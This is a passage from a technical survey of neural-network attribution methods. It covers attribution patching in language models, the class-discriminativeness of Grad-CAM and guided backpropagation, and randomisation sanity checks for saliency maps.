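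Each replacement takes a separate run, and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, already has 32,491 connections between its components. Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an activation e and a measure L of the model's behaviour,

change in L ≈ (e on the corrupted prompt − e on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂e

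with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is essentially gradient × input with a baseline. The corrupted prompt serves as the baseline, and the sign is reversed because the formula predicts the effect of removal. With zero activations as the baseline, it would be HiResCAM's product.

In language models, researchers can check each estimate directly against a real intervention, which image studies often don't do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice the size of the true effects. Even so, on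 two of three tasks, EAP recovered previously identified circuits (small sets of components that reproduce the behaviour) better than a slower search based on real patching. Ranking connections well enough to find a circuit evidently requires less accuracy than predicting each effect.

Saturation can make this estimate wrong, as it can in images. If L is flat at the clean prompt, the estimate is zero however much the replacement would change the output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and normal outputs, a popular choice of L, is always flat there because it is at its minimum. Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced EAP-IG, which averages the derivative over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. They found that averaging over five blends was enough.

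EAP-IG differs from integrated gradients, though, because its hidden activations follow a curve as the embeddings move in a straight line. It still multiplies the average derivative by the overall change in the activation, so completeness doesn't carry over to the connections. A slower variant moves the activations themselves in a straight line. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both versions also need a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one position by position.

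On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's correlation with real patching was above 0.8, and plain EAP's was lower on every task. But EAP-IG did not consistently have smaller errors, and it ranked the top 50 or so connections more accurately than EAP but the full set less accurately. The difference at the top mattered for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits did not reproduce the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections, because EAP had missed an essential link from the embeddings to the first layer. On another task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those from real patching quickly passed 80%.

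A larger comparison suggests a smaller benefit from averaging gradients. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored circuits by how far their behaviour departed from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7. They concluded that EAP-IG was the best method on average. Its mean score over the eleven combinations of language model and task was 0.07, against 0.08 for EAP. EAP-IG was better on four combinations, equal on four and worse on three. Its lead depends on one combination, in which it scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15.

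Changing the baseline had a larger effect. When EAP used average activations instead of those from the corrupted prompt, its mean score worsened to 0.19. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, which also replaces activations with those from the corrupted prompt.

Real patching did not always do better either. It scored 0.49 in the combination where EAP scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that it tests connections one at a time, while isolating a circuit means removing thousands at once. Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-n conflict for the same reason, since the exact effects of single removals need not predict the effect of removing many together.

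Researchers have not fully explained the errors of attribution patching. Many suspected layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout the model. To test this, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 small and briefly retrained the model, but the estimates were no more accurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that the error depends on how the rest of the network responds to a change. Earlier diagnostics used the curvature near the activation, which differed from the relevant quantity by factors of 2 to 66 and was almost uncorrelated with it. The paper adds a second-order correction, split into several steps when the change is large. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation.

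Attribution patching can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written commands. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, indistinguishable from chance. Anyone who uses attribution patching on a new model should first check its estimates against real patching on a sample of the model's components.

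## Whether the maps distinguish one class from another

A network computes a score for every class, so a user can request a map for any class, including one the network did not predict. Selvaraju and colleagues call a map class-discriminative if it locates the chosen category in the picture. A stricter definition requires the map to change with the class and mark evidence for that class and not for others. It is easy to confuse three claims: that the map changes with the class, that it highlights an object of that class, and that it marks what raised this class's score above the others.

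Suppose a network has filters for fur, whiskers and a long snout, and computes two scores:

S(cat) = 3·fur + 2·whiskers

S(dog) = 3·fur + 2·snout

Suppose that, in a photograph of a cat, fur and whiskers each have an activation of 1 and snout has an activation of 0. The score is 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", which gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. For "cat", gradient × activation assigns 3 to the fur and 2 to the whiskers. For "dog", it assigns 3 to the fur and 0 to the rest. The map changes with the class, and the map for "cat" lies on the cat. But its highest value is on the fur, which raised both scores equally and so did not favour "cat" over "dog".

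### Why guided backpropagation draws the same picture for every class

Selvaraju and colleagues report that pixel-level maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation are nearly identical for different classes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, confirmed this only for guided backpropagation. They chose two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the distance between the two maps. In VGG-16, the distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation maps.

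Gradient maps for different classes may still look alike to a person. Both signals pass back through the same layers with the same ReLUs active, and both maps end up as scattered specks. A large distance between the maps also doesn't mean they are good. Nie and colleagues found the same gap in a VGG-16 with random weights, where the gradient map is noise. So a map can change with the class without marking evidence for any class.

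Nie and colleagues explain guided backpropagation by starting with a random network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. For each patch of the picture, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to it, except those with a negative weight for the class. A filter w responds to a patch y only if w·y is positive, which means that the filter has a positive component along the patch. When many such random filters are added, these components accumulate while those in other directions cancel, so the sum resembles the patch. Together, the sums for all the patches resemble the picture. The class only determines which filters are added, and any large random selection gives about the same result. The true gradient also includes the filters with negative weights, so even the component along the patch cancels.

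Recovering the picture takes relatively few filters because each covers only a small patch. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A network whose 70,000 hidden units each took the whole picture as input recovered it less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so the image is recovered only in patches that contain such patterns. Nie and colleagues argue that in a trained VGG-16 every unit of the first fully connected layer sends back nearly the same picture, so a sum with positive weights reproduces that picture for any class. Their evidence is weak, because it rests on the similar spread of weights at two randomly picked units, but the maps behave as they predict. When a tiny adversarial change made the network label a panda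 "busby" (a fur hat), the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, although the gradient map changed greatly.

### Do the maps land on the right object?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task, which requires a method to label the object and draw a box around it. They kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

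| Method | Network | Wrong label | Wrong label or box | Wrong box among correctly labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 37.5% |
| CAM | Rebuilt VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 35.7% |
| Gradient map | VGG-16 | 30.38% | 61.12% | 44.2% |

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM comes from using a better classifier, since CAM placed its boxes slightly better when the label was right. When each method was allowed five labels, CAM had the lower total error, 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%.

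Most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so a method that always marked the main object would do well on this task. Variants of Grad-CAM show that the score depends little on telling classes apart. Using guided backpropagation's ReLU rule in the backward pass made the maps less class-discriminative, but the error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they come from a single crop of each picture.) Leaving out Grad-CAM's final ReLU raised the error to 74.98%.

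The pointing game uses pictures with several kinds of object. A method scores a hit if the hottest point of its map lies on an object of the named class. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by asking for maps of the network's five most likely classes, some of them absent from the picture. A class was rejected if the maximum of its map was below a threshold, and a correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an older method that passes a probability from the class down through the network. This test penalises maps that mark something for every class, but it uses the maximum before rescaling, which a displayed heat map no longer contains.

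Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing objects of exactly two categories and made maps for 90 image-category pairs. They asked 43 crowd workers which of the two categories each map depicted, collecting nine answers per map. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, while guessing would give about 50%. Guided Grad-CAM therefore scored about 17 points above guided backpropagation but only 11 above guessing. Workers saw Grad-CAM only in combination with guided backpropagation, so the result doesn't measure how well they would read a coarse Grad-CAM map.

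In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. They used a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so guided backpropagation conveyed most of the difference between the networks even though it barely distinguished the classes.

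### Grids of pictures with known classes

A box around an object is an imperfect answer key, because a classifier may rely on the background. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, instead joined four ImageNet pictures of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. They used only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls in that class's own cell:

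L = (positive attribution in the cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. A map that marks another cell may still be correct. For example, in a grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the network's score for the other breed.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, in which each cell has its own classifier that receives no input from the other three cells. They also put a second picture of the top-left class in the bottom-right cell. A map for the top-left classifier should give this copy no attribution, because the copy cannot affect that classifier's score. They ran both tests on VGG19 and ResNet-152 and applied every method at several layers.

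| Method | Layer | Four different classes | Separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | Close to chance | Near perfect |
| Integrated gradients | Last convolutional layer | High | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Pixels and middle layers | Poor | Poor |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | High | Lower, because it marks both copies |

Grad-CAM's usual advantage in locating objects comes largely from the layer where it is applied. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient × input located objects about as well. They also passed the stricter test, because the gradient is zero in the unconnected cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it also highlights the bottom-right copy, the same error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in their masked VGG-16. Passing the stricter test is a minimum requirement, as Rao and colleagues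 acknowledge, since it doesn't check which parts of the correct cell a map marks.

The pixel-level maps from integrated gradients scored near chance with four different classes, but blurring them revealed more information about the class. Rao and colleagues used a Gaussian filter, which lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. On VGG19, a filter 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 × 448 pixels raised the score above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also made the two methods' scores agree more closely from picture to picture. With a filter 129 pixels wide, their rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. Much of the similarity between pixel-level maps of different classes therefore comes from fine-grained noise over a coarser pattern that does depend on the class.

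Blurring improved the gradient × input maps on VGG19 but hardly on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the products. A VGG19 with batch normalisation behaved like the ResNet, which supports this explanation.

These results are for convolutional networks. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained on photographs of food, and most of the maps seemed unrelated to the picture. They attribute this to the mixing of information between distant patches. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports better localisation on a vision transformer with a modified form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which outperformed methods designed for transformers.

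### The dog in the "airliner"

In one example from the Grad-CAM paper, the maps located objects without explaining the network's prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues started with a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer" a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise.

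The probabilities determine only the gap between the two scores, which is about 46 in favour of "airliner", so the score for "boxer" may hardly have changed. If the example with the cat had a third class with the score 50·noise, and an invisible alteration raised the noise activation from 0 to 1, the probability of "cat" would drop to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but its score would still be 5 and its map would be unchanged. Even if the evidence for "boxer" had become much weaker, the rescaled map could look the same.

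Grad-CAM still locates the dog reliably here. Its "boxer" map shows evidence that counts towards the "boxer" score, but the evidence for "airliner" has outweighed it. A person who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell that the network had rejected that class.

Nie and colleagues treat a map of a panda image that survives an attack as a bad sign, which seems to conflict with Selvaraju and colleagues' result. But Nie and colleagues mapped the network's top class, which changed from "panda" to "busby", whereas Selvaraju and colleagues mapped "boxer" throughout. A map should change when the class does, but it may reasonably stay the same if the class and the evidence for it haven't changed.

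### Adding the same function to every score

A deeper problem is that the scores themselves are partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add one function g of the picture to the score of every class c:

S̃_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

In the softmax, the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every picture, and so does the training loss. The gradient of each score, however, becomes

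∇S̃_c = ∇S_c + ∇g

Since g can be any differentiable function, adding it to every score can give a single score any gradient. If the cat photograph has a patch of sky with an activation of 1, adding 10·sky to both scores gives 15 and 13. "Cat" still has a probability of 0.88, but the maps for "cat" and "dog" are now both hottest in the sky.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) changed how a trained VGG19 computes its class scores. They summed the activations at the top-left location of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then marked the upper left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze", while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. More training would not remove the addition, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

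Ordinary training can also produce milder versions of such a term. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two final layers on the same frozen network. The layers differed only by a fixed list of numbers added to the weights of every class, so their predictions were identical. Yet maps from layer-wise relevance propagation scored 65.7% in the grid test for one layer and 11.9% for the other. A low grid score may therefore reflect an arbitrary shift in the class scores instead of a fault in the method.

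Gairola and colleagues recommend training the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which is computed separately for each class as present or absent. A shared shift then changes the loss, so shifted layers are no longer equivalent in training. Final layers trained this way gave better-localised maps across a wide range of attribution methods and pretrained networks.

The altered VGG19's scores do depend on the corner, and the map correctly shows this. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore go too far in concluding that individual scores and their gradients are meaningless on their own. But a map of one score doesn't explain the label, because the label depends only on differences between scores.

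They also ask why gradient maps of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure if training constrains them so little. They hypothesise that exp(S_c) acts as a measure of how probable the picture and the class are together, so that the gradient of the score shows how to make the picture more typical of the class. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet to bring this implied probability closer to the real distribution of pictures, its gradient maps became more structured, though its accuracy on a set of 100 classes fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If the hypothesis is right, a clear map for "cat" may show what cats typically look like, including the fur they share with dogs.

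### Comparing a class with its rivals

The simplest remedy is to explain the difference between two scores, S_c − S_d, from which g drops out. To compare a class with all the others at once, a user can explain the logarithm of its probability:

log p_c = S_c − log Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

Its gradient is the one given earlier for the probability, divided by p_c:

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σₖ pₖ · ∇Sₖ

Adding g to every score adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds Σₖ pₖ · ∇g to the sum, which is again ∇g because the probabilities add up to one, so the two cancel. Separating class c from the sum gives

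∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) · ( ∇S_c − Σ αₖ · ∇Sₖ ), with αₖ = pₖ / (1 − p_c)

where the sum now covers only the other classes. The parentheses contain the gradient for the class minus an average for its rivals, in which likelier rivals count for more.

For the cat photograph, gradient × activation gives these values:

| Output explained | Fur | Whiskers | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(cat) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| S(cat) after adding 10·sky to both scores | 3 | 2 | 10 |
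| S(cat) − S(dog), with or without the addition | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| log p(cat), with or without the addition | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Both remedies leave only the whiskers, the feature that raised "cat" above "dog". In the version with the adversarial noise, the map of log p(cat) would give the fur 3, the whiskers 2 and the noise −50, showing why the network rejected "cat".

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM before its final ReLU are both linear in the class score, so the map of S_c − S_d is the difference between the two classes' maps. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses Grad-CAM to explain why a network predicted one class and not another. The integrated-gradients map of log p_c is not a simple combination of the class maps, because the probabilities change along the path from the baseline.

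Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted contrast in the parentheses, which Wang and Wang had proposed in 2022. They used a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species and chose pictures whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the top two species looked very similar, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. They then blurred everything outside a map's positive regions and measured each species' share of the top two's combined probability.

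| Regions kept | Share before | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the top species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Positive for the second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

When the network was shown only the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked for the second species, it still gave the top species a higher probability on average. Those regions contained evidence for the second species but not the features that distinguish it from the top species. Eriksson and colleagues note that the contrastive map was bound to do well in a test that measures probability, because it is computed from the gradient of that probability.

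The contrastive map's advantage nearly disappeared when one species dominated. For pictures whose second species had a probability below 0.1, keeping only the positive regions gave the top species a probability of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Such pictures have many weak rivals, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the rivals' maps largely cancel when averaged. The factor 1 − p_c also approaches zero, so a program that differentiates the probability may return mostly rounding error. Explaining the difference between the top species and one specific rival avoids both problems.

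Maps of a single score suit some uses better than contrastive maps. A radiologist who wants to see all the evidence for a tumour, for example, would want the map to include features that also suggest a cyst. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the better output to explain also depended on the method. CAM-based methods did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with class scores.

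## Tests that randomise the network, and what they show

A map can change with the class and still reveal nothing about what the network has learned, as the gradient maps of an untrained VGG-16 showed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this dependence directly, by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its maps changed. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's weights encode what it has learned, so a map that explains a trained network should change substantially when random numbers replace the weights.
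2. The maps from some methods hardly change.
3. Those methods therefore don't explain the trained network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares methods that fail these tests to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks much like some heat maps. A person who already knows that the picture shows a bird may mistake the bird's outline for the reason for the network's label.

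Few critics dispute the principle. They disagree about how much a correct map should change and how to measure the change.

### How the tests work

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues reset the weights of a trained network from the output layer downwards and recomputed the map for the same picture after each step. They reset Inception v3 in 17 stages, including the biases and the batch-normalisation values, so nothing learned remained at the end. In a variant, they reset one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

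In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of all the training pictures and trained a network until it gave more than 95% of those pictures their shuffled labels. Such a network has to memorise its answers, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a CT scan's map were the same whether the network had been trained on true or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

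The four measures of similarity were the same as in the random-vector experiment: rank correlation with and without signs, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns, and a correlation of edge directions. For 50 ImageNet photographs, the average similarity between a real map and random noise was below 0.005 on all four measures, so a high value indicates a resemblance.

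The result can depend on whether the measure includes the signs of the attributions. Suppose four pixels have the attributions 0.2, −0.4, 0.7 and −0.9 in the trained network, and 0.2, 0.4, −0.7 and −0.9 in the randomised one. Their rank correlation is 0.2 with the signs included, but 1 without them, because the two lists are then identical.

### Which methods passed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps didn't change, no matter how many layers were randomised. For an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps of digits, but the maps still marked most of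 the digit as positive evidence.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the correlation of edge directions remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. On Inception v3, it followed the same curve as the signed rank correlation for the plain gradient, which passed the test.

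Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, close to the scores of the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its maps are smooth and share local patterns even when their highest values are in different places.

The gradient of an untrained network can contain outlines even when it isn't multiplied by the picture. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an evenly coloured area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of on and off ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient.

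For example, if six pixels have the values 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, an arbitrary filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts the one to its left gives 3, 3, −1, 1 and 1, so only the middle ReLU is off. Leaving out the two end pixels, the gradient is 1, 2, −1 and 1. It differs from 1 only at the two pixels on either side of the edge, even though the filter was not trained.

### Signs and display

Sundararajan and Taly were replying to the earlier workshop paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues had compared only absolute values. The signed correlation for integrated gradients falls to zero on MNIST (see the section on gradient × input). When Sundararajan and Taly took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random vectors gives roughly the same correlation, so the input image alone can account for it.

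They also displayed positive and negative attributions separately. As they randomised the network, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative, and marks that had covered whole strokes became disjointed. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, because a randomised network no longer gives the original label a high score. Stretching every map to the full range of brightness hides this change in the sum.

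The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes the signed measure, so the two sides agree about the numbers. They still disagree about how people see the maps, which Adebayo and colleagues maintain is unaffected by properties such as completeness. Sundararajan and Taly agree that displays need more work, and they do not claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy. The criticism therefore holds for the usual picture of absolute values, but not for the numbers behind it.

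Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the resemblance between maps from the original and randomised networks comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. They randomised an Inception network in stages, starting from the top, and computed integrated gradients with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM with the original map was little more than half as high as with it. The signed rank correlation was near zero with or without the factor.

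Removing the factor doesn't fix the method, because it then returns the average gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution. But comparing the results with and without the factor shows how much of an outline comes from the picture, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend doing this routinely.

They found no such problem in text. For BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge the sentiment of film reviews, both versions had a median similarity near zero after randomisation. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers with no visible outline, and adding up the attributions of those numbers to get one value per word lets positive and negative values cancel.

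A test can also use the input as a control, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does for a weather-forecasting network. It compares the integrated gradients maps of the trained network with those of five randomised copies, and compares both sets with the input weather data.

### When the correct map should not change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map should mark the digit for a trained network and may well mark it for an untrained one too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs that show a single centred object. The objection also seems to apply to shuffled labels, because a network that memorises digits still has to use them.

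In their terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network has learned and which pictures the test uses. They propose comparing the maps over several tasks t that the same picture x could belong to:

effect of training = Σₜ P(t | x) · (map from the network trained on t − map from the untrained network)

They then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should mark, and compared gradient maps with guided backpropagation:

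- *Half digits.* They deleted the lower half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. For an intact digit, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of an untrained network.
- *Added shapes.* They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
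- *Pairs of photographs.* They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned this with about 77% accuracy. Its maps marked only the espresso, while those of an untrained network marked both halves.

Guided backpropagation did as well as the gradient on these tasks, so its maps depend at least partly on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. However, they compared only two methods and judged example maps by eye. Their evidence also doesn't justify using guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. If the map of a bird looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, a user can't tell from it what the trained network learned, even if a better map would also have looked the same for both.

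The test's results also depend on the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that draw boxes around objects. For each combination of network and method, they used 15 detections and scored by eye how strongly the maps changed, with higher scores for more change.

| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
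|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the method. But, as they point out, guided backpropagation scores well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and this network has none.

### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most thorough criticism of these tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised.

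One problem is noise. For two patches A and B taken from the same place in two maps, the SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and only C₂ remains in the second numerator. With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.0009, a common choice for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the second factor is about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance is not negative, unrelated maps give the lowest possible expected SSIM.

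A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get the best score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may explain part of the good results of gradient methods. The SSIM cannot distinguish this noise from a real response to the new weights.

Another problem is that resetting the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the class score can't depend on that pixel whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation.

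Strong activations also tend to keep dominating the score after randomisation. Suppose that two groups with the same number of activations feed one unit through random weights, and that every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. The map should therefore usually continue to mark the places that were most active in the last trained layer.

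A third reason applies to ResNets, whose skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also hardly changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

These arguments apply to the intermediate stages of the test, because no trained φ remains once every layer is random. Guided backpropagation failed at that final stage too, so surviving activations don't explain its failure, although the objection from Yona and Greenfeld may still apply.

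Binder and colleagues also found that the ranking reversed when they tested the maps by occlusion, hiding the parts of a picture that a map ranks highest. They blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The class probability fell substantially more with guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than with the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients.

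The failure in the randomisation test still matters despite this result. Blurring mainly removes edges and texture, so a map that traced them could do well without depending on the weights. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect test, because it produces implausible pictures and the result depends on how the patch is hidden. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test.

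### Repairs and current use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes much of the maps' noise. It also resets the layers from the bottom up, so strong trained activations don't persist. Gradient methods did worse than in the original test, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

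The efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully randomised copy. It sorts the attributions in each map into a histogram and computes the entropy H, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase:

(H after randomisation − H before) / H before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to give a less informative map, and therefore one with higher entropy. The score avoids the SSIM's bias towards noise, but the histogram it uses doesn't record where in the map the values lie. If the highlighted area moved from the dog to the sofa and the mix of values stayed the same, the score would be zero.

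The rankings differed considerably between the original test and the efficient version, in which guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their versions generally scored better than the original, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74. They report that the maps from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. The original study had reported no change for guided backpropagation, which suggests that even a yes-or-no result depends on how much change is required to pass.

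The result of a randomisation test can still depend on how the maps are compared. Two maps with the values 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, 1, 0.9 rank three pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists, is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar case from a vision transformer that produces its own heat map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation of the patches was negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the original and new maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which by itself would look like a clear failure of the test. For integrated gradients, the cosine similarity fell to 0.628, the largest change among the methods compared.

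The test is now routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity, and Hedström and colleagues have added their versions to Quantus, a public software library. Papers that introduce a new method often include it as a brief check. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), for instance, shows a map of a sea lion gradually turning into noise as the layers of VGG-16 are randomised, and cites this as support for its method. A single example judged by eye is weak support, since the original study warned against relying on visual inspection.

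### What a pass and a failure establish

If a map looks the same after the whole network is randomised, even when the comparison includes the signs of its values, it can't serve as evidence of what the trained network learned about that picture. That also makes it unsuitable for finding faults in the network. Failing this test doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights on every task, as the pairs of photographs show. If only the upper layers are randomised, a similar map may even be correct.

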